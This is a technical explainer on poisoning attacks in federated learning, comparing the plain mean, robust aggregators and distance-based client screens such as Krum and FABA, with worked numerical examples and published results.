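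The number of dogs the model misclassifies depends on φ, the share of all dog examples labelled "cat". Training settles where the multipliers pⱼ − tⱼ average to zero, so for typical dogs the model predicts "dog" with probability 1 − φ and "cat" with probability φ. It still classifies these images as dogs until φ exceeds one half. Ambiguous images are misclassified at a smaller φ. If a model trained on clean labels gave an image probabilities of 0.7 for dog and 0.2 for cat, relabelling would change these to 0.7(1 − φ) and 0.2 + 0.7φ, and cat would become the more likely label at about φ = 36%.

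This φ can differ widely from the attacker share δ when clients hold different classes. Perifanis and Pavlidis (2026), in *Federated Art Chase*, trained a model to recognise sketches in ten classes, using ten clients with different class mixes. Attackers relabelled all their circles as donuts. The server started from an already accurate model and ran FedAvg for 50 rounds, and the clients trained only the output layer.

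| Attackers among ten clients | Share of averaging weight | Share of circles relabelled | Test circles read as donuts | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0.6% | 97.62% |
| 1 | 9.8% | 2.2% | 0.6% | 97.64% |
| 3 | 34.3% | 64.3% | 12.6% | 96.48% |
| 5 | 50.1% | 21.4% | 0.6% | 97.68% |
| 10 | 100% | 100% | 97.8% | 87.92% |

Five attackers with half of the averaging weight had no effect, because they held only a fifth of the circles. Three attackers who held most of the circles did some damage. By the reasoning above, the model should eventually have given most circles the attackers' label, but it did so for only 12.6% by the last round, when the rate was still rising. The clients had also received the sketches that were hardest for the initial model, so the relabelled circles may have had little in common with ordinary ones. Each row comes from a single run, and the attackers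 differ from row to row.

Overall accuracy is a poor measure of damage to a single class. In the last row, the model misread nearly every circle, but accuracy fell by only 9.7 points because circles made up a tenth of the test set. With 100 equally common classes, misreading every example of one class would lower accuracy by just one point. Overall accuracy shows the damage much more clearly when attackers flip labels in every class.

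The same problem occurs in generative models. In *Targeted Label-Flipping and Oversampling Attacks on Federated Conditional GANs*, Shah and Ghosh (2026) attacked image generators that produce pictures of a requested class. The damage to the targeted class grew in proportion to the poisoning strength, while the deviation from the true distribution grew only with the square of that strength. A weak attack therefore caused noticeable errors in one class but barely changed quality measures that ignore labels.

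### The early federated experiments

Tolpegin, Truex and colleagues published early evidence of this pattern in *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems* (2020). They divided CIFAR-10 photographs and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, evenly and at random among 50 clients. The server picked five clients per round for 200 rounds. Each attacker relabelled all its examples of one class as another. Most results are averages over ten runs.

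When the attackers relabeled dogs as cats, the share of test dogs that the model classified correctly fell from 69% to 20% with 30% attackers, and to zero with 40%. Overall accuracy fell only from 78.3% to 74.4% with 40% attackers. The errors on dogs alone should have lowered it by nearly seven points, so the model must have improved on other classes, most likely cats, since it now classified almost every ambiguous animal as a cat.

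With 10% attackers, the damage was narrow. Changes are in percentage points, and the last column sums the changes for the other eight classes.

| Relabelling | Accuracy on the source class | Accuracy on the target class | Other eight classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane to bird | −6.28 | +1.58 | 0.34 |
| Automobile to truck | −6.22 | +2.28 | 0.16 |
| Dog to cat | −6.12 | +3.00 | 0.17 |
| Trouser to dress | −2.23 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
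| Coat to shirt | −9.96 | +2.40 | 0.09 |
| Shirt to T-shirt | −8.87 | +2.59 | 0.20 |

The mix of labels alone doesn't explain these numbers. If it did, pairs that a clean model often confuses would be easier to attack. A clean model mistook 200 test dogs for cats but only 16 airplanes for birds, yet attacks on the two pairs did about equal damage.

One reason may be that the server averaged only five clients per round. With 20 attackers among 50 clients, attackers were the majority in about 31% of rounds. If a round had three or four more attackers than the one before, accuracy on the source class could drop by 40 to 60 points, and it could recover by as much when the number of attackers fell again.

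The gradient formula explains why the model recovers so quickly. Once the model classifies dogs as cats, each correctly labelled dog produces a gradient close to the maximum length, so honest clients' updates strongly correct the error. When attackers took part only in the first 75 rounds, the final model was about as good as one trained without them, although a few CIFAR-10 runs needed 50 to 100 extra rounds.

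Attackers in the late rounds did lasting damage because training ended before the model could recover. When the final round included at least one attacker, accuracy on the source class was on average 12 points lower for the photographs and 24 points lower for the clothing than when all five clients were honest. An operator with a labelled test set can guard against this by checking each class's accuracy over the last rounds and choosing which model to keep.

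### Well-chosen flips

An attacker can choose which examples to falsify instead of relabelling a whole class. In *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels*, El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi (2025) asked how much damage the most harmful choice of labels could do under plain averaging.

An attacker who can change only labels has a finite set of gradients to choose from. With ten examples and three classes, there are at most 3¹⁰, or 59,049, gradients, one for each combination of labels. They all contain the same ten feature vectors, placed in different rows. An attacker who can also change the inputs can produce many more gradients.

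Carefully chosen labels can still lower accuracy considerably. In tests with ten classes of handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 photographs, changing 5% of the labels lowered accuracy by 10% to 19%. With two classes, changing 0.1% of the labels lowered it by about 6%, and changing 25% left some models no better than guessing.

Random flips are much weaker in theory. If false labels are spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, they weaken the evidence for the true class, but it remains the most common label until 90% of the labels are false. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi also find that well-chosen flips have an advantage over random ones, although it can shrink when the inputs aren't scaled to a common length. The damage therefore depends on how the labels are flipped as well as how many are false.

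These results are closer to an upper bound than to a prediction of what a real attack would do. The simulated attacker knows the current model and everyone's data, and chooses new labels at every training step. Someone who relabels a dataset once before training has none of these advantages. The models were also simple, and most had a single layer. Restricting the attacker to labels does seem to protect the server somewhat. When the attack was not limited to labels, Bouaziz, Usunier and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning*, reduced neural networks to random guessing with as little as 1% of poisoned examples.

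The well-chosen flips barely changed the length of the updates. With scaled inputs, the attacker's gradients were on average between 0.04% and 2.8% longer than honest ones. The gap may have stayed small, rather than growing as in the three-class example, because small training steps and small inputs kept these models' predictions close to uniform, where honest and flipped gradients are equally long.

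El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi found that, for a given number of false labels, an attacker does more harm with access to a larger part of the data than by flipping a larger share of a small part. Suppose an attacker can falsify 50 labels. With access to only 50 examples, it has to change them all, while with access to 500 it can pick the most harmful 50. When the accessible part was small, the share of labels flipped within it hardly affected accuracy.

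This suggests ten coordinated clients that each falsify a tenth of their labels could do more harm than one client of the same size that falsifies all of its labels. The ten would also be harder to detect, because the change in a client's gradient is proportional to its share of false labels, so each gradient would change roughly a tenth as much.

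## Choosing between the plain average and rules that limit influence

A server can reduce the harm from a few attackers without excluding any clients from the round by replacing the mean with a robust aggregator, which limits how far any one report can move the result. This also limits the influence of honest clients, and when they hold very different data, it can reduce accuracy more than the attackers would have.

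### How the rules work

To compute the coordinate-wise median, the server sorts the clients' values for each model parameter and takes the middle one. To compute the trimmed mean, it drops the k largest and k smallest values for each parameter and averages the rest.

Suppose seven clients each report a value for one parameter. Six honest clients report 2, 4, 5, 5, 6 and 8, and the seventh would report 5 if it were honest.

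| The seventh client reports | Mean | Median | Trimmed mean, k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (honest) | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| −5 (sign flipped) | 3.57 | 5 | 4.4 |
| −500 (flipped and amplified) | −67.1 | 5 | 4.4 |

The trimmed mean falls slightly because it now drops the false value instead of the honest 2, so the 2 counts toward the average. Making the false value more extreme has no further effect.

In statistics, such a rule is said to have bounded influence, because one value can move the result only so far. A rule's breakdown point is the smallest share of outliers that can make it fail (Wang, Sheng and colleagues, 2026, *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data*). In the example, one attacker can move the mean to any value, but it takes two to do this to the trimmed mean and four for the median. Without extra knowledge about the data, no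 rule has a breakdown point above one half, because the server can't tell which half is honest.

Attackers can do harm well below the breakdown point. If three of the seven clients report very low numbers, the median is the lowest value reported by an honest client.

Centred clipping, from *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, handles whole updates rather than single parameters. The server starts from a guess v at the right answer and limits each update's distance from v to a radius τ:

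new v = v + (1/n) Σᵢ (xᵢ − v) × min(1, τ/‖xᵢ − v‖).

Norm clipping limits each update's distance from zero, while centered clipping limits its distance from a reference value v. With v = 5 and a limit of τ = 3, the honest clients' deviations from v in the example cancel out, and the seventh client can lower the result by at most 3/7, to 4.57, whether it reports −5 or −500.

The same rules can also be derived by choosing a loss function. The mean minimises the sum of squared distances to the reports, so a report's influence grows with its distance. The Huber loss grows linearly beyond τ, so influence is constant there. Wang and colleagues prove that minimising the Huber loss is equivalent to centred clipping. They propose a truncated quadratic loss that is flat beyond τ, so a report further away than that has no influence. With this loss and the same starting guess, the seventh client's −5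 is ignored and the result stays at 5, but a false value of 2.1 would still count in full and lower the result to 4.59.

A constant pull can add up when the attackers all pull the same way. Wang and colleagues show this with ten honest points around (0, 0) and nine attackers near (10, 10). The Huber rule settled away from the honest mean even when it started there, while the truncated loss ended close to it. They also prove that the Huber rule's error grows with the attacker share and the spread of the honest updates. However, the truncated loss discards an honest client's whole contribution if its update lies beyond τ. The ideal τ also depends on the honest mean and spread, which the server has to estimate using medians of all the updates.

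With majority voting, each client sends only the sign of each gradient entry, and the server moves each parameter by a fixed step in the direction that gets more votes. Because clients send no magnitudes, an attacker gains nothing by amplifying a flipped gradient, but flipped votes can still change the result when the honest vote is close. Suppose gradients are noisy enough that each honest client has a 60% chance of sending the right sign for some entry, and clients err independently. A majority of 11 honest clients is then right 75% of the time. If three of the 11 flip their signs, this falls to 62%.

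*SignSGD with Federated Defense* (Park and Lee, 2024) weights the votes to recover this loss. The server estimates how often each client's signs disagree with the result, and gives a client with error rate p the weight ln((1 − p)/p). A client that is wrong 40% of the time gets a weight of 0.41, and one that is wrong 60% of the time gets −0.41. The negative weight reverses the client's votes, so the server can make use of a consistent sign flipper. Park and Lee prove that convergence speed then doesn't depend on the number of attackers, as long as they are a minority. Under label skew, however, an honest client with rare data might also disagree with the majority more than half the time, and the server would reverse its votes too.

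### What honest clients lose

The rules above work best when honest clients roughly agree. Suppose instead that each of ten clients holds images of a single digit, and that one pixel is bright (1) in every 3 and dark (0) in every other digit. A model with a single layer should learn that this pixel indicates a 3. At the start, when the model assigns every digit the same probability, the client with the 3s reports an increase of 0.9 times the step size in the weight that links the pixel to class 3. The other nine clients report 0, because the pixel is dark in all their images.

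The mean of these ten reports is 0.09, so the model starts to learn from this pixel. The median and the trimmed mean with k = 1 are both 0. The nine clients also report 0 in every later round, so under either of these two rules the model never learns from the pixel, even though no client is attacking.

In practice, rules that limit influence can lose a lot of accuracy. Shejwalkar and colleagues compared rules on CIFAR-10 photographs with 1,000 clients whose data differed. The mean reached an accuracy of 86.6%, the median 84.2% and a majority vote on signs only 35.1%.

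Differences between honest clients also lower the share of attackers that any rule can withstand. One common condition limits the average squared distance between the honest gradients and their mean to G² + B² times the squared length of that mean. As *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* explains, no algorithm can then guarantee a useful result against arbitrary attackers once their share exceeds

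1/(2 + B²).

This limit is one half for B = 0, one third for B² = 1 and one tenth for B² = 8. A federation may therefore reach the limit when only a tenth of its clients are compromised, even though the median's nominal breakdown point is one half.

B depends on batch size as well as on the clients' data. *On the Gradient Heterogeneity Dynamics of Adversarially Robust Federated Regression* (Toso, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) shows that in linear regression B² shrinks in proportion to the number of fresh examples each client uses per round, so larger batches can raise the limit. They don't remove the part of G that arises because the right model differs from client to client. The result also assumes that inputs have the same simple statistics at every client, so it may not carry over to image classifiers.

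### Why the mean can do better against false labels

Peng and colleagues compare the mean with robust rules using two quantities. The honest spread ξ is the largest distance between any honest client's gradient and ∇f, the gradient of the honest clients' average loss f. The poisoned disturbance A is the same measure for the attackers' gradients. ξ and A must bound these distances for every model that training might reach.

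A short calculation gives the mean's error. If the attackers' average gradient is ∇f + a, the mean of all gradients is

(1 − δ)∇f + δ(∇f + a) = ∇f + δa.

Training stops where this is zero. At that point, the honest gradient has length δ‖a‖, which is at most δA, so the remaining error, measured as the squared length of the honest gradient, is at most δ²A². Peng and colleagues prove a bound of this order for training with momentum, in which each client uses one random example per step.

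The factor ρ limits the error of a robust rule. The rule's output is never further from the honest mean than ρ times the largest distance between an honest report and that mean. The remaining error is of order ρ²ξ². No rule can have a ρ below δ/(1 − 2δ) or 1, whichever is smaller.

If all clients hold the same mix of data, ξ is close to zero and a robust rule leaves almost no error, while the mean's error still depends on A. If clients hold very different data, ξ is large and the robust rule may lose its advantage.

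#### How large the disturbance can be

For softmax regression, a classifier with only an output layer, Peng and colleagues prove that

A ≤ 2√K × (the largest length of any client's mean feature vector),

where K is the number of classes and the features are not negative, as with pixel brightness. Whatever its labels, a client's gradient is at most √K times as long as its mean feature vector, and two such gradients can differ by at most twice the longest possible length. Changing labels can't break this bound, because it doesn't depend on them.

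The same upper bound holds for ξ, with the maximum taken over honest clients. If each honest client also has a class to itself, ξ can't be much smaller. For example, with K = 10 and nine honest clients, ξ is at least 0.8 times the largest mean feature length. Peng and colleagues conclude that A and ξ are of the same order when the data are very skewed, provided attackers' features are about as long as everyone else's.

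A and ξ can be of the same order and still differ considerably. With ten classes, A could be up to 6.3 times the largest mean feature length, which is nearly eight times the lower bound on ξ. In the experiments, A and ξ were close when each client held one class, which supports the argument more strongly than the bounds alone.

#### Why no rule can remove the error

Peng and colleagues also prove a lower bound. For any algorithm that doesn't know which clients are honest, there are cases in which the remaining error is at least of order

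δ² min(A², ξ²).

In a small example, nine clients report 10, one reports 0, and exactly one of the ten is an attacker. If the attacker is the client that reported 0, the honest clients' average is 10. If the attacker is one of the other nine, the honest average is 80/9, or about 8.89. The server receives the same reports in both cases, so any estimate it chooses will be off by at least 0.56 in one of them. The mean of all ten reports is 9, which is off by 1 in the first case and by 0.11 in the second. The median is 10, which is exactly right in the first case and off by 1.11 in the second.

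When A is no larger than ξ, the mean's error matches the lower bound, so no other rule can improve on its worst-case error by more than a constant factor. The table compares the bounds in units of ξ², omitting constants, when A and ξ are of the same order.

| Attacker share δ | Mean, δ² | Trimmed mean, δ²/(1 − 2δ)² | Centred clipping, δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.010 | 0.016 | 0.1 |
| 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.56 | 0.3 |
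| 0.4 | 0.16 | 4 | 0.4 |

The bounds for the mean and the trimmed mean are close at δ = 0.1 and far apart at δ = 0.4. They are only upper limits, so a bound of 4 for the trimmed mean doesn't prove that it does 25 times worse than the mean. The bounds also omit large constants. With nine honest clients and δ = 0.1, the factor ρ² that Peng and colleagues prove for the trimmed mean is 1.27, compared with 0.016 when the constants are left out. The bounds show what the error depends on, but they don't predict accuracy.

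As a rough test, ignoring constants, the mean has the smaller bound when A is less than ξ/(1 − 2δ). At δ = 0.1, this holds if the attackers' gradients are less than 1.25 times as far from the honest average as the most unusual honest client's gradient. At δ = 0.4, they can be up to five times as far. A server can't measure either distance directly without knowing which clients are honest, but it could estimate both in a trial with trusted clients, some of them training on deliberately flipped labels.

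### What the experiments found

Peng and colleagues ran tests with ten clients, one of which flipped its labels by the inverse or the dynamic rule. They divided the data evenly, by a Dirichlet distribution with α = 1, or with one class per client. Besides the trimmed mean and centred clipping, they tested FABA, which repeatedly discards the update furthest from the average, and LFighter, which groups clients by their output-layer gradients to detect flipped labels.

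For softmax regression on handwritten digits, the mean was clearly the worst rule when the data were evenly mixed. At α = 1, FABA and LFighter did best. With one class per client, the mean did best, though every rule fell well short of training without an attack. Neural networks gave a similar result with one class per client, and the trimmed mean failed there. With evenly mixed data, nearly all rules came close to attack-free accuracy. When two or three of the ten clients were attackers, the mean was still generally best with one class per client.

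The test with one class per client favours the mean because the attacker is the only client with its digit. A perfect screen would exclude the attacker and leave the model with no examples of that digit and at most about 90% accuracy. Including the attacker does little further harm, because no honest client labels the same images differently. A hospital federation in which several members see the same disease would be a harder test of the mean.

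A second experiment varied the skew and the share of its own labels that the single attacker flipped. The table gives some of the test accuracies, in percent, for a two-layer network on the same digits.

| α | Attacker's labels flipped | Mean | Centred clipping | Trimmed mean | FABA | LFighter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | none | 94.4 | 93.9 | 94.3 | 94.1 | 94.2 |
| 5 | all | 94.2 | 93.8 | 93.7 | 94.2 | 94.4 |
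| 0.1 | none | 94.1 | 92.5 | 91.3 | 94.0 | 91.7 |
| 0.1 | all | 83.3 | 83.1 | 80.5 | 94.3 | 94.5 |
| 0.03 | none | 94.3 | 93.0 | 85.2 | 86.3 | 85.2 |
| 0.03 | all | 83.1 | 81.5 | 75.1 | 74.4 | 94.0 |
| 0.01 | none | 94.6 | 91.6 | 80.1 | 86.8 | 86.8 |
| 0.01 | all | 85.1 | 82.8 | 72.6 | 77.3 | 81.6 |

When the data were only slightly skewed across clients (α = 5), the choice of rule made little difference. Under heavy skew (α = 0.01), the trimmed mean lowered accuracy by more than 14 points even with no labels flipped, a larger drop than the attacker caused under the plain mean. When the attacker flipped 40% of its labels, the plain mean's accuracy stayed between 93.9% and 94.7% at every level of skew.

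But FABA and LFighter sometimes did better than the mean under strong skew. When the attacker flipped all its labels at α = 0.1, the mean lost 11 points while FABA and LFighter lost nothing. LFighter also did far better than the mean at α = 0.03, although it reached only 83.1% there when the attacker flipped 80% of its labels. With a single attacker, a screen probably either excludes it or excludes an honest client instead, which would explain such sharp changes in the results. The results support the mean over the trimmed mean and centred clipping under strong skew, but they don't show that the mean beats a screen that correctly excludes the attacker.

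Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Topology-Independent Robustness of the Weighted Mean under Label Poisoning Attacks*, extended the analysis to networks without a server, where each client combines its neighbours' models. The mean's error depends on the share of attackers in the whole network, while a robust rule's error depends on the largest share among any honest client's neighbours, which can be much higher. In one network, a single attacker among ten clients made up a third of the group that some honest clients averaged over. The mean did best there when data was strongly skewed across clients, but robust rules again did better when it was evenly mixed.

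A server that picks a few clients per round can draw more attackers than its trimmed mean is set to handle. Suppose a fifth of a large population are attackers and the server picks ten clients at random. Setting k = 2 matches the expected number of attackers, but about 32% of rounds will include three or more. Protecting against those rounds requires a larger k, which discards more honest values in every round.

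### Whether the argument carries over to sign flipping

The theorems of Peng and colleagues cover only false labels, but the calculation for the mean is easy to adapt. The following derivation assumes one gradient step per round and s = 1. Let the attackers' honest gradients average ∇f + e, where e is no longer than ξ. They send the negative of this, so the mean is

(1 − δ)∇f − δ(∇f + e) = (1 − 2δ)∇f − δe.

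This is zero where the honest gradient has length δ‖e‖/(1 − 2δ). The remaining error is therefore at most

δ²ξ²/(1 − 2δ)².

Apart from constants, this bound matches the trimmed mean's, so the mean loses the advantage it had against label flippers at high attacker shares. The result agrees with the one-parameter example, where w ended at 11.25 when a tenth of the clients flipped signs and had data that aimed at 0 instead of 10. There, e has length 10, and the error is 0.1 × 10/0.8 = 1.25.

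With amplification, the same steps give a bound of

δ²s²ξ²/(1 − δ − δs)²

as long as δs is below 1 − δ. At δ = 0.2, the mean's bound is 0.11ξ² for s = 1 and 9ξ² for s = 3, and at s = 4 there is no bound at all. The bounds for robust rules don't depend on s. Limiting influence is therefore worth much more against attackers who can amplify their updates than against those who can't.

The derivation also assumes that e stays bounded. It does in softmax regression, because reversing a gradient leaves its length unchanged. In a deeper network, a sign flipper keeps increasing the loss on its own examples. If few honest clients hold similar examples to counteract this, the weights can grow, which makes the attacker's gradients grow too. Label flippers are less likely to cause this, since they are still minimising a loss.

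Centred clipping can also fail. Wang and colleagues tested the equivalent Huber rule on moderately skewed digit data with five attackers among 20 clients. It reached 97% accuracy under label flipping but only 10%, no better than guessing, under bit flipping, an attack that reverses signs. The truncated loss reached 96% under both attacks.

### Very small attacker shares

In 2021, before there was any proof that the plain average could be the better choice, Shejwalkar and colleagues argued that it was good enough for large networks of phones because attackers would be so rare. They tested attacks on it with the proportions of attackers they considered realistic.

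| Data | Accuracy without attack | 0.1% send updates from false data | 0.01% send false updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST, handwritten characters | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR-10, photographs | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase, shopping records | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

False data did little harm, even though an attacker could hold up to 100 times as much data as the average client. Shejwalkar and colleagues found that capping the amount of data per client was a highly effective defence. In federations of up to 100 organisations, false data had no effect on the plain average.

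False updates, however, lowered accuracy on FEMNIST by ten points under the plain average. Shejwalkar and colleagues still call the average highly robust, but a loss that large would be serious for most services. Only 0.01% of clients were malicious, so with 50 clients per round, an attacker took part in about one round in 200, and each false update must have done a lot of damage. This can happen because the plain average doesn't limit the length of an update. With norm clipping or another robust rule, most attacks by 1% of clients lower accuracy by less than one point. The evidence therefore supports using an average with a length limit instead of the plain average.

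Later work partly extends this conclusion to larger shares of poisoned clients. *Enabling Privacy-Preserving Cyber Threat Detection with Federated Learning* (2024) reports a negligible loss of accuracy when up to 5% of clients train on poisoned data. Even when 40% of clients did so, the effect was minor if each poisoned a quarter of its samples. This fits Peng and colleagues' finding that the mean is robust to partial flipping.

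The assumption that attackers are rare has become harder to defend. Shejwalkar and colleagues assumed that the provider blocks fake accounts, but *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* (2024) considers injecting fake clients more realistic than taking over genuine ones. Where anyone can register many clients cheaply, the cost of breaking into phones is a poor guide to the likely share of attackers.

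### Which rule to start with

The table gives reasonable starting points. All of them assume that the server also limits update length and caps the sample count per client.

| Expected attack | Attacker share | Honest clients' data | Starting point |
|---|---|---|---|
| False labels | Below 1% | Any | Mean |
| False labels | 10% to 30% | Evenly mixed | Median or trimmed mean |
| False labels | 10% to 30% | Several classes per client, in uneven amounts | Mean, after a screen for label flippers |
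| False labels | 10% to 30% | One or two classes per client | Mean |
| Reversed signs, s = 1 | Up to about 20% | Any | Mean, preferably after a screen |
| Reversed and amplified signs | Any minority | Evenly mixed | Median or trimmed mean |
| Reversed and amplified signs | Any minority | Strongly skewed | Mean, with a strict length limit and a screen |

The last row is the least certain. Strong skew makes the median and trimmed mean less accurate, while amplification makes the plain average unsafe without a limit on update length. Even with that limit, attackers who hold a large minority of the weight can still reverse the average.

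None of these aggregation methods reliably protects a single class. If attackers hold most of the examples of a class, a model trained with the mean will eventually learn their labels, and one trained with the median may too. An operator worried about a particular misclassification therefore needs to test for it.

Secure aggregation may limit which rules the server can use, because it reveals only the sum of the clients' updates. The server can compute the mean from that sum. It can also take a majority vote if clients send only signs, since it needs just the total of the signs for each entry. For the median and the trimmed mean, the server has to sort individual values, so it must either see every client's update or use cryptography that takes much more computation.

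## Screening clients by distance between updates

A server that averages updates can still exclude suspicious clients first. One way to find them is to measure the distance ‖u − v‖ between pairs of updates u and v. If honest clients send similar updates, an attacker's update should be some distance from theirs.

### Krum and Multi-Krum

Blanchard and colleagues call their rule Krum. Suppose n clients report and the server expects at most f attackers.

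1. The server computes the squared distance between every pair of updates.
2. For each client, it adds up the squared distances to the n − f − 2 nearest other updates. The sum is the client's score.
3. It keeps the update with the lowest score and discards all the others.

Krum requires n > 2f + 2. With ten clients there are 45 distances to compute, and with 1,000 clients about half a million.

The score leaves out distant updates because two attackers could otherwise work together. Suppose eight honest clients report numbers close to 5 that add up to 40, and two attackers report −85 and −5. The mean of all ten is −5. The mean has the smallest total squared distance to the reports, so a rule that counted every distance would choose the second attacker's report. With f = 2, Krum counts only the six nearest reports, so the −85 doesn't affect the honest clients' scores.

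Krum discards almost all the honest clients' work, and Multi-Krum uses more of it by averaging m updates. Blanchard and colleagues select these updates by running Krum m times, removing the chosen update from the pool each time. Their proof requires n − m > 2f + 2, so with ten clients and f = 3 it covers only m = 1. A faster version computes the scores once and averages the m updates with the lowest scores. They left the proof for this version open. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) later proved a guarantee for a slightly altered form with m up to n − f, and *Byzantine Machine Learning* (2026) derives an upper bound on Multi-Krum's error relative to the spread of the honest updates. From here on, Multi-Krum means the faster version with m = n − f.

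### Bulyan

A large change to a single parameter can have little effect on the distance between whole updates. Suppose two honest updates with a million entries differ by 0.01 in each entry, which puts them 10 apart. If an attacker increases one of those differences a hundredfold, to 1, the distance rises only to 10.05. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault designed Bulyan to prevent attackers from exploiting this in *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* (2018).

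1. The server runs Krum, moves the chosen update to a list, and repeats this until the list holds n − 2f updates.
2. For each parameter, it finds the median of the listed values and averages the n − 4f values closest to it.

Bulyan requires n ≥ 4f + 3, where n is the number of clients and f is the maximum number of attackers, so tolerating three attackers takes at least 15 clients. Under this requirement, at least 2f + 3 updates reach the second step, and at most f of them come from attackers. A sign flip changes every parameter, so the second step matters less against sign flipping than against an attacker who concentrates on a few parameters.

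### FABA

Xia, Tao and colleagues (2019), in *FABA*, compare updates with their mean instead of with one another.

1. The server computes the mean of the updates that remain.
2. It deletes the update farthest from that mean.
3. It repeats both steps until it has deleted as many updates as it expects attackers, then averages the rest.

Xia and colleagues compared FABA with Krum on handwritten digits. Of the 32 machines, 23 each sent a gradient computed from four images, and nine sent random noise. After ten passes through the data, accuracy was 95.3% with FABA and 81.1% with Krum. Krum used four images per step and FABA used 92, which probably explains most of the difference. The experiment didn't test FABA against flipped signs or labels.

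### What the server must know

All four methods need an estimate of the number of attackers.

| Method | The server must set | Most attackers allowed among ten clients | Updates in the final average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | f | 3 | 1 |
| Multi-Krum | f and m | 4 in the 2022 version | m, at most n − f |
| Bulyan | f | 1 | n − 4f for each parameter |
| FABA | the attacker share | 4 | n − f |

If the server sets f = 2 and there are three attackers, at least one of them stays in FABA's average. If it sets f = 3 and there is only one attacker, FABA discards at least two honest clients in every round. Xia and colleagues suggest starting with few deletions and increasing the number during training if there seem to be more attackers.

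Li and colleagues compared aggregation rules with every client taking part in every round, which kept the number of attackers constant. A network of phones can't include every client in each round.

### Ten clients, three of them flipping signs

Suppose seven of ten clients are honest and three flip signs with s = 1. Each honest update is g plus independent random noise that is k times as long as g. In a model with many parameters, independent noise vectors are nearly perpendicular, so their squared lengths add up. In units of ‖g‖², the squared distances are:

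- 2k² between two honest clients, because g cancels and two noise vectors remain
- 4 + 2k² between an honest client and a flipper, because their difference also contains 2g
- 2k² between two flippers

With f = 3, Krum scores each client by its five nearest updates. An honest client has six honest neighbours, so its expected score is 5 × 2k² = 10k². A flipper has only two other flippers nearby, so its five nearest updates include three from honest clients, and its expected score is 10k² + 12. The table also shows the squared distances from the mean that FABA uses for its first deletion.

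| Noise k | Krum score, honest | Krum score, flipper | FABA distance, honest | FABA distance, flipper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 12 | 0.36 | 1.96 |
| 1 | 10 | 22 | 1.26 | 2.86 |
| 3 | 90 | 102 | 8.46 | 10.06 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 1,012 | 90.36 | 91.96 |

Reversing an update always adds 12 to a flipper's Krum score, but noise raises every client's score, so the relative gap shrinks as the noise level k grows. A flipper's score is more than twice an honest client's at k = 1, 13% higher at k = 3, and about 1% higher at k = 10.

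These are expected scores, and real clients don't all have equally noisy updates. At k = 3, a flipper ties with the honest clients if its squared noise is 6.6 instead of 9. Since squared noise is inversely proportional to the number of examples in a batch, the flipper needs only 36% more examples per batch than the honest clients. At k = 1, even a flipper with no noise would score 17, well above the honest clients' 10.

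When the scores are clearly separate, Krum and Multi-Krum both exclude all three flippers. But Krum also excludes six of the seven honest clients, a false-positive rate of 86%, while Multi-Krum keeps all seven. Zhang and colleagues also conclude that both rules work against simple sign flipping.

Each correct deletion makes the remaining flippers easier for FABA to detect. The mean of all ten updates is 0.4g, apart from noise, and a flipper's squared distance from it exceeds an honest client's by 1.6. Deleting one flipper moves the mean to 0.56g and raises the difference to 2.2, and deleting a second raises it to 3. If the server deletes an honest client first, the difference falls to 1.3, which makes another mistake more likely.

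The proofs require much less noise than these examples. For ten clients and f = 3, Blanchard and colleagues' guarantee for Krum holds only if k is below about 0.11. The guarantee covers any attack, so a flipper may well be easy to exclude at higher noise levels. The gradient shrinks as training converges, so k grows. Blanchard and colleagues therefore prove only that training reaches a region where the gradient is small compared with the noise. For FABA, Xia and colleagues assume that every honest update lies within ε of the honest mean. Every update that survives the deletions then lies within ε/(1 − 2δ) of that mean, or 2.5ε for δ = 0.3.

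### Larger batches and momentum

Averaging over more examples reduces the noise but not g. The length of the noise is inversely proportional to the square root of the batch size, so a batch nine times as large lowers k from 3 to 1. Lowering k from 1 to the 0.11 in Krum's guarantee would require a batch about 83 times as large again.

Momentum averages over rounds instead. In *Fixing by Mixing* (Allouah, Gupta and colleagues, 2023), each client keeps a running average m of its gradients and sends that:

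new m = β × old m + (1 − β) × current gradient.

If the true gradient changes slowly, this running average settles close to it, and the squared noise falls to (1 − β)/(1 + β) of its original size. With β = 0.9 that fraction is 1/19, the same reduction as from using batches 19 times as large. Noise of k = 3 shrinks to 0.69, and the expected Krum scores fall from 90 to 4.7 for honest clients and from 102 to 16.7 for flippers.

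Momentum helps most when clients take part in every round. A phone that takes part once a month has only an old average of its gradients to build on, or none. Like larger batches, momentum doesn't remove the differences between updates that come from differences in clients' data, because those are the same in every round.

### Flippers that send the same update

So far, each flipper has reversed its own noisy update. If the three instead agree to send identical copies of one reversed update, the distance between them is zero. Each flipper's Krum score then falls from 10k² + 12 to 6k² + 12, which is the sum of its squared distances to three honest clients.

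At k = 1 the flippers' score is 18, still above the honest clients' 10. At k = 3 the flippers score 66 and the honest clients 90, so Krum chooses a flipper, and Multi-Krum averages all three flippers with four of the honest clients. Apart from noise, that average is 0.14g, while the plain mean of all ten updates would be 0.4g, so the attack does more damage with the screen than without it. The screen begins to favor flippers over honest clients at k = 1.73 under Krum, and at k = 2 in FABA's first deletion.

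A server could easily check for exact copies, but the attackers could add a little noise to each copy. More generally, attackers who know how widely the honest updates spread can keep their own updates within that range, so distance screening won't flag them.

### False labels

A label flipper is harder to find by distance because its update resembles an honest one. Suppose false labels change an update by half the length of g, and all three attackers use the same rule. The squared distance between an honest client and an attacker is then 2k² + 0.25, and the attackers' Krum scores are only 0.75 higher than those of honest clients. At k = 1, an attacker scores 10.75 and an honest client scores 10.

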